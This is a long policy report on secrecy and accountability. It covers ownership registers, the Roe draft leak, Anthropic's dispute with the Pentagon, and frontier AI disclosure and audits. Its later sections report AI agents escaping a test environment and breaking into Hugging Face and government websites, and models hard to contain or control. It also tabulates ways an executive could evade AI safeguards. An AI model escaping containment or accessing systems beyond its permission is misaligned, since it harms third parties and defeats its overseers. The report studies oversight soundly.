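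It also held that the principle of transparency concerns what public institutions do, and does not by itself justify publishing facts about private people. A minister who secretly owns a state contractor therefore has a much weaker claim to privacy than an ordinary shopkeeper. But a company's name doesn't show which of the two owns it. A separate register of ministers' companies would help only if ministers declared them honestly, and a corrupt minister would leave out the contractor.

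Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers soon after the ruling. Journalists and anti-corruption groups objected, although the court had said that the press and groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* argued that these watchdogs should get access automatically, without justifying each search. A reporter starting an investigation often can't say which company matters, and may also have to explain the suspicion to officials of the government under investigation.

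Registers that stayed open were not always easy to use. A year after the ruling, 14 countries still had public registers, but Hungary's required identification and a fee, and allowed only one download at a time, according to Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*.

A new EU directive presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics have a legitimate interest in ownership registers if their work concerns money laundering or the crimes behind it. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* says they should get general access instead of applying case by case. Countries had until July 2025 to provide this access, and several missed the deadline. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reports that Ireland refused Transparency International's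 request when it tested the registers that September. Kyckr's *EU UBO register access 6AMLD guide 2026*, a guide for businesses, says Czechia closed its public register in December 2025 until it had new procedures in place. It also says registers have had to answer requests within 12 working days since November 2026.

The result is tiered disclosure. In Italy, for example, the authorities can see everything, banks can check their customers, and anyone else must show a legitimate interest, according to Mondaq's *Beneficial ownership register new access rules enter into force*. The EU's court has since accepted such limits in a case about Italian trust arrangements. The court noted that countries can restrict access further in exceptional cases where disclosure would endanger an owner, eucrim's *ECJ* reports.

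### A leaked draft and an unfinished vote

On 2 May 2022 Politico published a draft US Supreme Court opinion overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. Justice Samuel Alito had written the draft, and Politico reported that four other justices had voted with him. The court issued its final ruling on 24 June.

For those seven weeks, the death of one justice could have changed the result. Justices can switch sides until the court issues a decision, and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that a judge's vote doesn't count if the judge dies before then. If a nine-member court is split five to four and one of the five dies, the vote is tied and the lower court's ruling stands. An attacker who knows the vote therefore knows which five justices to target, and that an attack could only change the result before the decision is issued. If the vote were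 six to three, one death wouldn't change the outcome.

In the abortion case, Chief Justice John Roberts supported the disputed Mississippi law but did not want to overturn *Roe*. If one of the five justices who did had been killed, only four of the remaining eight would have voted to overturn it, so *Roe* would probably have survived that case. A president who supported abortion rights would then have nominated the replacement. Alito said later that year that the leak had given people a rational reason to think they could stop the ruling by killing a justice.

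On 8 June Sophie Roske, a 26-year-old from California, went to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's street in Maryland with a pistol and a knife. Roske saw two deputy marshals outside the house, walked away and called the emergency services. Roske pleaded guilty to attempted murder, and in October 2025 a judge imposed a sentence of just over eight years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for at least 30.

According to an FBI affidavit, Roske was upset about the leaked draft and a recent school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and expected Kavanaugh to vote to loosen gun laws. Roske spoke of suicidal thoughts and of wanting to give life a purpose. Investigators found online messages about stopping the court from overturning *Roe* and about how killing even one justice could change the court's votes for decades.

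This record partly supports Alito's argument. Nobody had leaked the vote in the gun case, so Roske was relying on Kavanaugh's reputation. Someone who wants to change a court's votes for decades has the same incentive before, during and after any particular case. Keeping drafts secret removes only the extra incentive that comes from a known vote and a deadline. Roske had found Kavanaugh's address online, which would have been just as useful to him without the leak.

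The leak's effect on other judges is even harder to establish. KCMO Talk Radio's *Marshals Service Data* says that threats have escalated especially since the leak, and the Marshals' count rose from 403 in fiscal 2022 to 630 the following year. But the final ruling would have angered people even if no one had leaked the draft.

Disclosing a vote early makes more sense in a legislature, where constituents can call their representative before the vote. Supreme Court justices don't answer to voters, so the public could protest about the leaked draft but had no formal way to change it. The court published its votes and reasons once the decision was final, so unlike the Fed's transcripts, they needed to stay private for only a few more weeks after the leak.

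### When safety is also convenient

Officials can have good reason to be afraid and still benefit from hiding something. In November 2024 Curtis Johnson won a seat in the Minnesota House. His opponent sued, and in December a judge ruled that Johnson had not lived in the district for the required six months. He had rented a flat there, but his opponent's supporters had watched it and gathered evidence that he lived elsewhere. Each party had won 67 seats, so his false claim to live in the district could have affected control of the House.

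A document check might well have cleared Johnson, since he did have a flat in the district. Under the 2026 law, his opponent might never have learned which flat to watch. A party leader could have obtained the address but could not have shared it. This is a real loss, although to the people inside, supporters watching a politician's home can look much like a stalker.

Addresses can also expose conflicts of interest. In 2018 reporters discovered that Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, had rented a room for $50 a night in a Washington flat part-owned by a lobbyist's wife. An agency ethics lawyer first concluded that the rent was reasonable, then said he had not had all the facts.

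Schuman had this kind of arrangement in mind when he criticised a proposal by Klobuchar and Senator Ted Cruz to let members of Congress have their personal details removed from the internet. A lawmaker's address isn't usually news, but it is if a lobbyist owns the flat. The proposal also covered lawmakers' routes to and from work, and Schuman told Roll Call that an overzealous official could stretch this to include directions to a speech. The proposal exempted journalism, but he wasn't sure the exemption would protect his weekly newsletter.

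Minnesota's law leaves a similar gap. Officials must list property they own other than their main home, but they can now hide the street address of any place where they or their close family live, even temporarily, by certifying that they reasonably fear for their safety. Previously the disclosure board decided whether to waive the requirement for a second home, and the official had to show good cause. The town and county remain public, but a reporter would now find it harder to discover that a developer seeking planning permission had sold an official a lakeside house at half price.

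Legislators could tell whether an official's safety concern is real or a pretext by offering privacy on the condition that someone independent checks what the official hides. An official who only fears an attack loses little by agreeing.

### Checking an address without publishing it

When a candidate claims to live in a district, an election office can keep the address on file and publish only the district, as Minnesota now does. The Johnson case suggests also providing a way to challenge the documents. A voter with specific grounds could ask a judge to investigate, and the judge could order the release of electricity bills or send an inspector to the flat. The opponent's lawyer could see the address under an order not to share it. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an address is in the district without revealing the address, but an official can already check that in minutes, and neither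 method shows whether the candidate actually lives there.

An ethics body could use the hidden addresses to look for conflicts of interest. Software like Zhejiang's could compare them with property records and lists of lobbyists. The body could then publish a finding, for example that a legislator rents from a registered lobbyist at half the local rate, without revealing the address. It would have to search the records itself, because the facts it is given may be incomplete, as they were when Pruitt's ethics lawyer wrote an opinion that he later had to revise. It would also need leaders whom the officials it reviews could not dismiss.

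Officials can also log who opens a sensitive record, which might have helped the Supreme Court in 2022. Its investigators found that 82 employees, besides the justices, had access to the draft opinion, but they could not identify the leaker, partly because the court kept poor track of who handled such documents. For home addresses, a logging system could alert the police when one person looks up dozens of unrelated officials. It would not record searches of a data broker's copy, so brokers would need similar rules or a duty to remove the addresses.

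A log of who searched an ownership register can endanger those people if owners see it. When EU negotiators agreed new rules on access to the registers, Maíra Martini of Transparency International warned that owners might still be able to learn who was looking into them (Transparency International EU, *EU reaches deal on anti-money laundering rules*). Estonia tells citizens which official opened their file, which protects the weaker party. With an ownership register, the weaker party may be the person searching, such as a freelance reporter investigating a crime boss's shell company. An independent data protection authority could keep the log, check it for misuse and tell owners only about searches that broke the rules. Legislators, however, should be told immediately if a stranger obtains their home address.

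## The Pentagon's AI contracts: who can refuse a government's orders

Elliot Richardson could refuse President Nixon's order in 1973 because Nixon needed a person to carry it out. If a government uses AI to carry out its orders, the company that supplies the AI may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The government responded by trying to end the company's business with every federal agency and military contractor.

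### Two limits and an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of the dispute, and the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it were largely undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual restrictions for them, such as those on offensive cyber operations, but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contract terms, and once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not read officials' requests, change the model or switch it off.

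The Pentagon worked under these limits for well over a year. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended one limit on the grounds that existing law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans, and the other on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

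On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating its products as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without limits, on the grounds that national security depended on Claude.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei a draft contract and said they were "very close".

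Michael argued over four pages that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, wanted a role in approving operations, and had become hostile in the press. He later said Anthropic's executives had told him officials would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use. By late March the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and instead claimed that the company might tamper with the next version.

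### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to an OpenAI employee's personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, the contract prohibits domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about Americans, and the use of the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI can build in its own safeguards and station its own engineers with the military. For now, it will not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA.

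The employee does not think the ban on directing weapons restricts much. An autonomous drone has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, so nobody would run it on a large model in a distant data centre. The employee expects the models may eventually help people choose targets, which the contract does not rule out. Amodei was harsher, calling the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

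On paper, these limits are close to those Anthropic wanted, so it is hard to explain by the limits alone why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently. The difference may lie in who decides whether a particular use counts as mass surveillance, which the essay does not settle. OpenAI's engineers and safeguards may even make it better able to stop a task in practice than Anthropic was.

### Two courts, two answers

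Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | The 2018 supply chain security act |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, whatever their motive |
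| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

The courts' readings of the statutes differ less than their rulings do. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It also accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch. But it reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever.

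The main conflict is over free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. This is a good explanation of why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but a weaker one of why Hegseth tried to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin had to consider that wider ban and found that no law authorised it. She also noted that Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation.

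Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals court. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered only deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

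On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 act remains in place for now.

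### Should a supplier have a veto?

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can cut off the money, but neither can dismiss Amodei. This is the best argument for the government, and it holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court agreed that elected leaders and their appointees must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A commander under attack can't wait while a supplier's lawyers discuss what "autonomous" means. And the next company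 to refuse might do so to help a political candidate.

Anthropic's best argument is that a company can decline a sale without taking command of the army. Hegseth himself told the company that he had many other suppliers. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how its models fail. And its refusal provided some of the check on government that officials' refusals used to provide. Because Anthropic refused publicly, Congress and the voters learned which limits the Pentagon would not accept.

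Competition between suppliers creates a problem for both arguments. One company's refusal barely restrains the Pentagon if it can choose among five good models. The refusal is a powerful check if no other company has a good enough model, but then an unelected executive does have a veto over defence policy. Suppliers are also easy to pressure. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, and a company with less money or weaker convictions might well have given in.

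Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits into law. If a statute banned the government from using AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, a contract for "all lawful uses" would not allow it, whichever company signed it.

### Rules for a government's own AI

Forethought proposes rules that would not depend on suppliers refusing orders on moral grounds. It says government AI should follow the law and not serve partisan interests. It also says the military should buy its AI from several independent providers, and no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

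The rule about command should specify how many units one officer may control. Suppose an army has 12 units of armed robots and any three could seize the capital. No officer should then control more than two, and the robots should reject an order that transfers a third to the same officer. This limit can't fully bind a US president, who is commander-in-chief of all 12. But the president's orders could be required to pass through at least six officers, each of whom could refuse. That would restore some of the human restraint that automation removes.

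Buying from several suppliers mainly protects against secret loyalties. If one company's executive has corrupted its models, the other companies' systems can still resist. This works only if the models are independent, because two suppliers that train on outputs from the same third model could inherit the same flaw.

Forethought also wants terms of service to be enforced by technical means, which Anthropic's contract terms were not. But the appeals court's ruling makes technical enforcement legally risky for suppliers. If a model refuses a prohibited task, its maker has arguably manipulated the product to deny the military a function, which is how the majority defined a supply chain risk. A company would face less legal risk if Congress required the safeguard.

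### An AI that refuses illegal orders

Human soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed giving AI agents a similar disposition, which they call law-following AI. Such an agent would help its user with lawful tasks but refuse to break the law for anyone, including a head of state. If it worked, a president who replaced soldiers with robots still couldn't make them fire on peaceful protesters.

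Disputed laws are much harder for an AI to follow. Suppose that on 3 March Hegseth had told a law-following AI to issue the designation against Anthropic. In August a judge held that one of the designation's legal bases was invalid, and in September three appeals judges split over the other. The AI would have had to predict these rulings in March.

Courts have the best claim to interpret the law, but they usually rule months later, and somebody's interpretation has to prevail in the meantime. If the AI defers to the executive's lawyers, a secret opinion like the one behind the NSA's phone records programme could make almost anything "lawful". If it relies on its own reading, the company that trained it has great influence over what the law means, which brings back the supplier's veto.

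A reasonable compromise would depend on how clear the law is and whether the harm is reversible. The AI would refuse plainly illegal orders. In a doubtful case, it could carry out a reversible order, such as drafting a letter, while reporting its doubt to a court-appointed lawyer. It would hold an irreversible order, such as a strike on a target inside the country, until that lawyer or a judge approved it. Battlefield systems would need rules, agreed in advance, that allow faster decisions.

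An AI can also break the law without being able to tell. The OpenAI employee imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent sees one taxpayer's file and can't know why it was selected. Suppose the agency normally audits 1% of taxpayers, but audits 500 of its leaders' 10,000 most prominent critics instead of 100. If careful software can find a questionable deduction in most returns, each of the 500 audits may look justified. As with the corruption warnings in China, only comparing the critics' audit rate with everyone else's would expose the abuse, so an outside reviewer needs records of how the whole system behaves.

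### Why expert government is hard to inspect

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that this problem is much older than AI. In 1887 Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways because judges and legislators could not keep up with the industry. But the more expertise an agency has, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to judge its work, which Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during the Supreme Court's discussions of a technical pollution case.

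American law responded by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Judges could then check whether an agency had followed a sensible procedure without redoing its science. Over time, the procedures became a burden. Caputo's example is a recent change to the limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

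The Supreme Court has recently tried to simplify the system by moving power to people the public can identify. In June 2026 it overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress limit the president's power to fire the heads of expert agencies. Caputo accepts that the ruling makes it clearer whom to blame, but thinks it sacrifices expertise the government needs. Under the ruling, an AI regulator inside the executive branch would also have little protection from a president it was supposed to restrain.

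Caputo instead proposes making complex government easier to understand. An AI system could explain a technical decision in plain language, identify the assumptions behind it, and let a judge or a congressional committee search a record too long for them to read. Caputo calls this quality scrutability, which includes being able to tell why an agency made a decision and which official is responsible for it. AI also adds to the systems that need inspecting. US agencies have already reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, including 445 that they classify as high-impact.

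Caputo proposes that agencies keep a Model and System Dossier for each AI system they use in official decisions. It would document the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which version was running when each decision was made. An agency would need to go through a new legal process when a model update effectively changed the rule the system applied. Judges would no longer defer to an agency because of its general expertise, but only if it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo calls this "deference to audit".

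### One benefit denial, step by step

In an invented case, Ana applies for a disability benefit with only a rural doctor's handwritten notes as evidence. An AI system recommends refusal, an official approves the recommendation in under a minute, and Ana receives a letter giving "insufficient evidence of treatment" as the reason. She sues, and the judge orders the agency to produce the dossier.

According to the purpose entry, the system should summarise evidence and identify gaps, and an official should make the decision. The log for Ana's case shows how little time the official spent on it, so the judge can ask whether a person really made the decision. The version entry shows the agency had installed an update nine days earlier.

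According to the evaluation entry, the agency tested both versions on 10,000 past claims that doctors had judged valid, and each version wrongly rejected 3% of them. Ana's lawyer asks for the results by type of evidence.

| Valid claims in the test | Wrongly rejected by the old version | Wrongly rejected by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 with typed records | 270 (3%) | 180 (2%) |
| 1,000 with handwritten records | 30 (3%) | 120 (12%) |
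| All 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 300 (3%) |

The update made the system better for most people but four times worse for people like Ana. An audit standard that required only overall accuracy would have missed this. The monitoring entry shows that appeals from rural applicants had doubled within a week and nobody had investigated.

The judge also learns that the old version asked applicants for missing records, whereas the new one recommends refusal. That is arguably a new rule about who must prove what, so the agency should have followed the required process before adopting it. The judge can send Ana's claim back for a proper decision and order the agency to review every handwritten claim since the update, which would also help people who could not afford to sue.

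If the audit had been sound, the judge would have had good reason to trust the system in general, but not to assume that it was right about Ana. Ana would still have needed a person to look at her file.

The proposal's central weakness is that a judge who can't evaluate an agency's science may not be able to evaluate an audit of its AI either, and could end up deferring to auditors instead of agencies. Much would then depend on who chooses the auditors. The dossier also suits decisions about benefits better than decisions about war, because a rejected applicant can sue, while the target of a secret operation usually can't. American law already exempts military functions from its ordinary rule-making procedure.

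### Keeping logs without watching everyone

An investigator who suspects politically motivated audits needs a log of who gave the system which instructions, as well as a dossier describing the system. The objection is that a log of everything officials do is itself a form of total surveillance. It would contain citizens' tax and medical files. It would also show a leader which officials had doubts, and the experience of the Fed and of Vietnam's assembly suggests that officials would then keep their doubts to themselves.

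The log should therefore cover official acts and leave out private life and most deliberation. It would record an instruction to open an audit, the official who gave it, the system's response, and any decision to override a refusal. It would not cover officials' own phones. If an official asks a government model whether an order is legal, the question should stay out of the shared log.

Nobody should be able to read the log alone. The agency could encrypt it and split the key among a court, an inspector and a legislative committee so that any two of them could open it. In a simplified version, the secret key is 42 and the shares are points on the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*. The court receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 59, the inspector receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 76, and the committee receives the value at *x* = 3, which is 93. Together, the court and the inspector can see that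 the line rises by 17 at each step, so they subtract 17 from 59 to recover 42. The court alone can't work out the key because it knows only one point, and a line through one point can have any slope. Real systems use huge numbers and clock arithmetic so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

If opening the log required all three shares, a president could block every investigation by leaving the inspector's post vacant. If any two of the three shares were enough, a president would have to disable two institutions to block access, but could read everything by controlling only two. If the log required three of five shares, both numbers would rise to three.

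Retention periods should depend on the kind of decision. An agency could delete the log of a routine benefit decision once the appeal deadline has passed and auditors have taken their sample. It should keep logs of domestic surveillance, uses of force and overridden refusals for some years after the responsible leader leaves office, because prosecutors may not be free to act sooner. Deletion should be automatic unless a court has ordered the agency to keep a record. A daily cryptographic commitment, held by the court, would reveal whether anyone had edited the log or deleted part of it early.

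### How a determined executive could get round the rules

| Rule | Way round it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Get a secret legal opinion that allows the act | Publishing legal interpretations, and an opposing lawyer with a security clearance |
| No partisan use | Select people by something that tracks party, such as where they donate | Independent comparisons of how the system treats each group |
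| Distributed command | Put loyal officers in charge of every unit | Fixed terms, and confirmation by the legislature |
| Several suppliers | Threaten each one until all accept the same terms | A court hearing before any exclusion takes effect |
| Law-following AI | Retrain the model or replace it with an obedient one | Hardware that runs only versions an outside body has tested and signed |
| Model and System Dossier | Appoint friendly auditors or classify the system | Auditors whom a court appoints and who have security clearances |
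| Logs of official use | Give orders by phone or use an unregistered model | Weapons and payment systems that reject any order without a log entry |

Most of the safeguards in the last column need a court that can act in time and an executive that obeys it. In the Anthropic case, Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after the company sued. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and did not rule on it until September. A large company can survive that wait, but a group using AI to seize power might need only a day. The restrictions on command and on irreversible orders therefore have to work before anyone reaches a judge.

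## Frontier AI companies: disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

The Pentagon could test the version of Claude it had installed before relying on it, but outsiders can't test the models that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, keep for themselves. Outsiders can therefore learn from a company's products only the minimum that its leaders can do with AI. Some US states now make these companies disclose more, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. The hardest decisions are about what to withhold, as two of the companies found in December when they discovered weaknesses in cryptography.

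### The models companies keep

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

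OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The public has since been able to use versions of Astra, but in August outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it could do.

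When a company withholds a dangerous model to keep it from criminals, its leaders get the exclusive access that worries Forethought. If the model can speed up AI research or break into other organisations' computers, those leaders may be gaining power that no customer, regulator or rival can see. As companies decide that more models are too dangerous to sell, outsiders have a greater need for another way to learn about them.

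### Who should see what

Forethought proposes tiered disclosure, the approach Congress took to the surveillance court's opinions. It would prefer full disclosure, but accepts that some details would help attackers or give away trade secrets.

| Information | Who gets it in full | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do, including those used only inside the company | Trusted bodies | Everything that is safe to publish |
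| Who uses the models, for what, and with how much computing power | Trusted bodies | A redacted version for high-stakes uses, such as military work and AI research |
| The model specification, which sets out how a model should behave | Its users, plus several outside bodies for high-stakes uses | The full text, or a redacted one for high-stakes uses |
| The company's assessment of the risk of a coup | Trusted bodies | A redacted version |

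The trusted bodies include a significant number of the company's employees, executive-branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and experts such as independent auditors. A chief executive might win over one of these groups but would struggle to win over all. Companies should also be open about their safeguards against a coup and about how well their models follow the specification.

Suppose a chief executive's office spends 11 days using a fifth of the company's computing power to look for flaws in military software. Legislators and auditors would see the full record of this. The public might see only that the office had used a fifth of the computing power for security research, but that would be enough for a journalist to ask why. Forethought wants auditors to have enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate. Without that check,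 the company could redact anything embarrassing.

Sharing information with more people makes a plot harder to hide, but it also makes a dangerous method easier to steal. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the secret would have a 90% chance of lasting the year among 20 people, but only a 37% chance among 200. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what a model can do more widely than how to make it do it. For example, 200 people could know that a model can design a new kind of cyberattack, and who has been using the model, while only a handful see the attack itself.

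### What three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact it to protect trade secrets or security if they explain why. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public doesn't see these summaries.

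New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar and takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the commitment companies signed at the White House.

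| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Six companies that signed |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | Nothing |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
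| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yes, with reports to the company's board |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

A law's definition of an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

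Other intrusions came to light slowly. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a critical essay that draws on press reports, Görgen (2026) writes that OpenAI learned in August that an agent had entered the website of Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Reporting deadlines don't help when a company hasn't noticed an incident. OpenAI failed to notice its agents' intrusions into two US government websites, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them.

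The laws also barely cover a company's own leaders. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of a few causes, such as help with making biological weapons, a model escaping its developer's control, or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who used a fully obedient model to gain political power without bloodshed would probably fall outside this definition. The fines are also small relative to the size of the companies. Görgen reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, and a $1 million fine is one two-millionth of that.

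### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees any fixes.

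Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had previously promised to. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the industry.

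Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step in many ways because it could lead to a standard for self-regulation. A voluntary agreement can also move faster than Congress, which was deadlocked. The text leaves room for later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Its main weakness is that, as Görgen points out, no public authority receives the audit reports. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so it can be a forum in Bovens's sense, but only if the directors don't depend on the person they are judging. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. An audit that found him misusing the company's models would reach a committee whose members he could remove.

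The government's own testing rules are secret too. Newsday reported that an executive order from June 2026 set up a process for companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know how the government vets the models. The next month, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

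The government has a good reason to hide the exact test questions, because a company could train its model to pass them. But this doesn't justify hiding what the government tests for or what happens when a model fails. Without that information, voters can't tell a demanding test from a formality, or notice if officials are easier on a company that has pleased the president.

Some companies now say they want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, though this would not cover models that a company never releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". That influence is a good reason not to let those people write the rules alone. Experts quoted in PBS News'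 *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspect that the two companies are trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

### What an auditor can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine companies' confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence readers can place in the result.

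| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company about a particular system | Best current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller examination of systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
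| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

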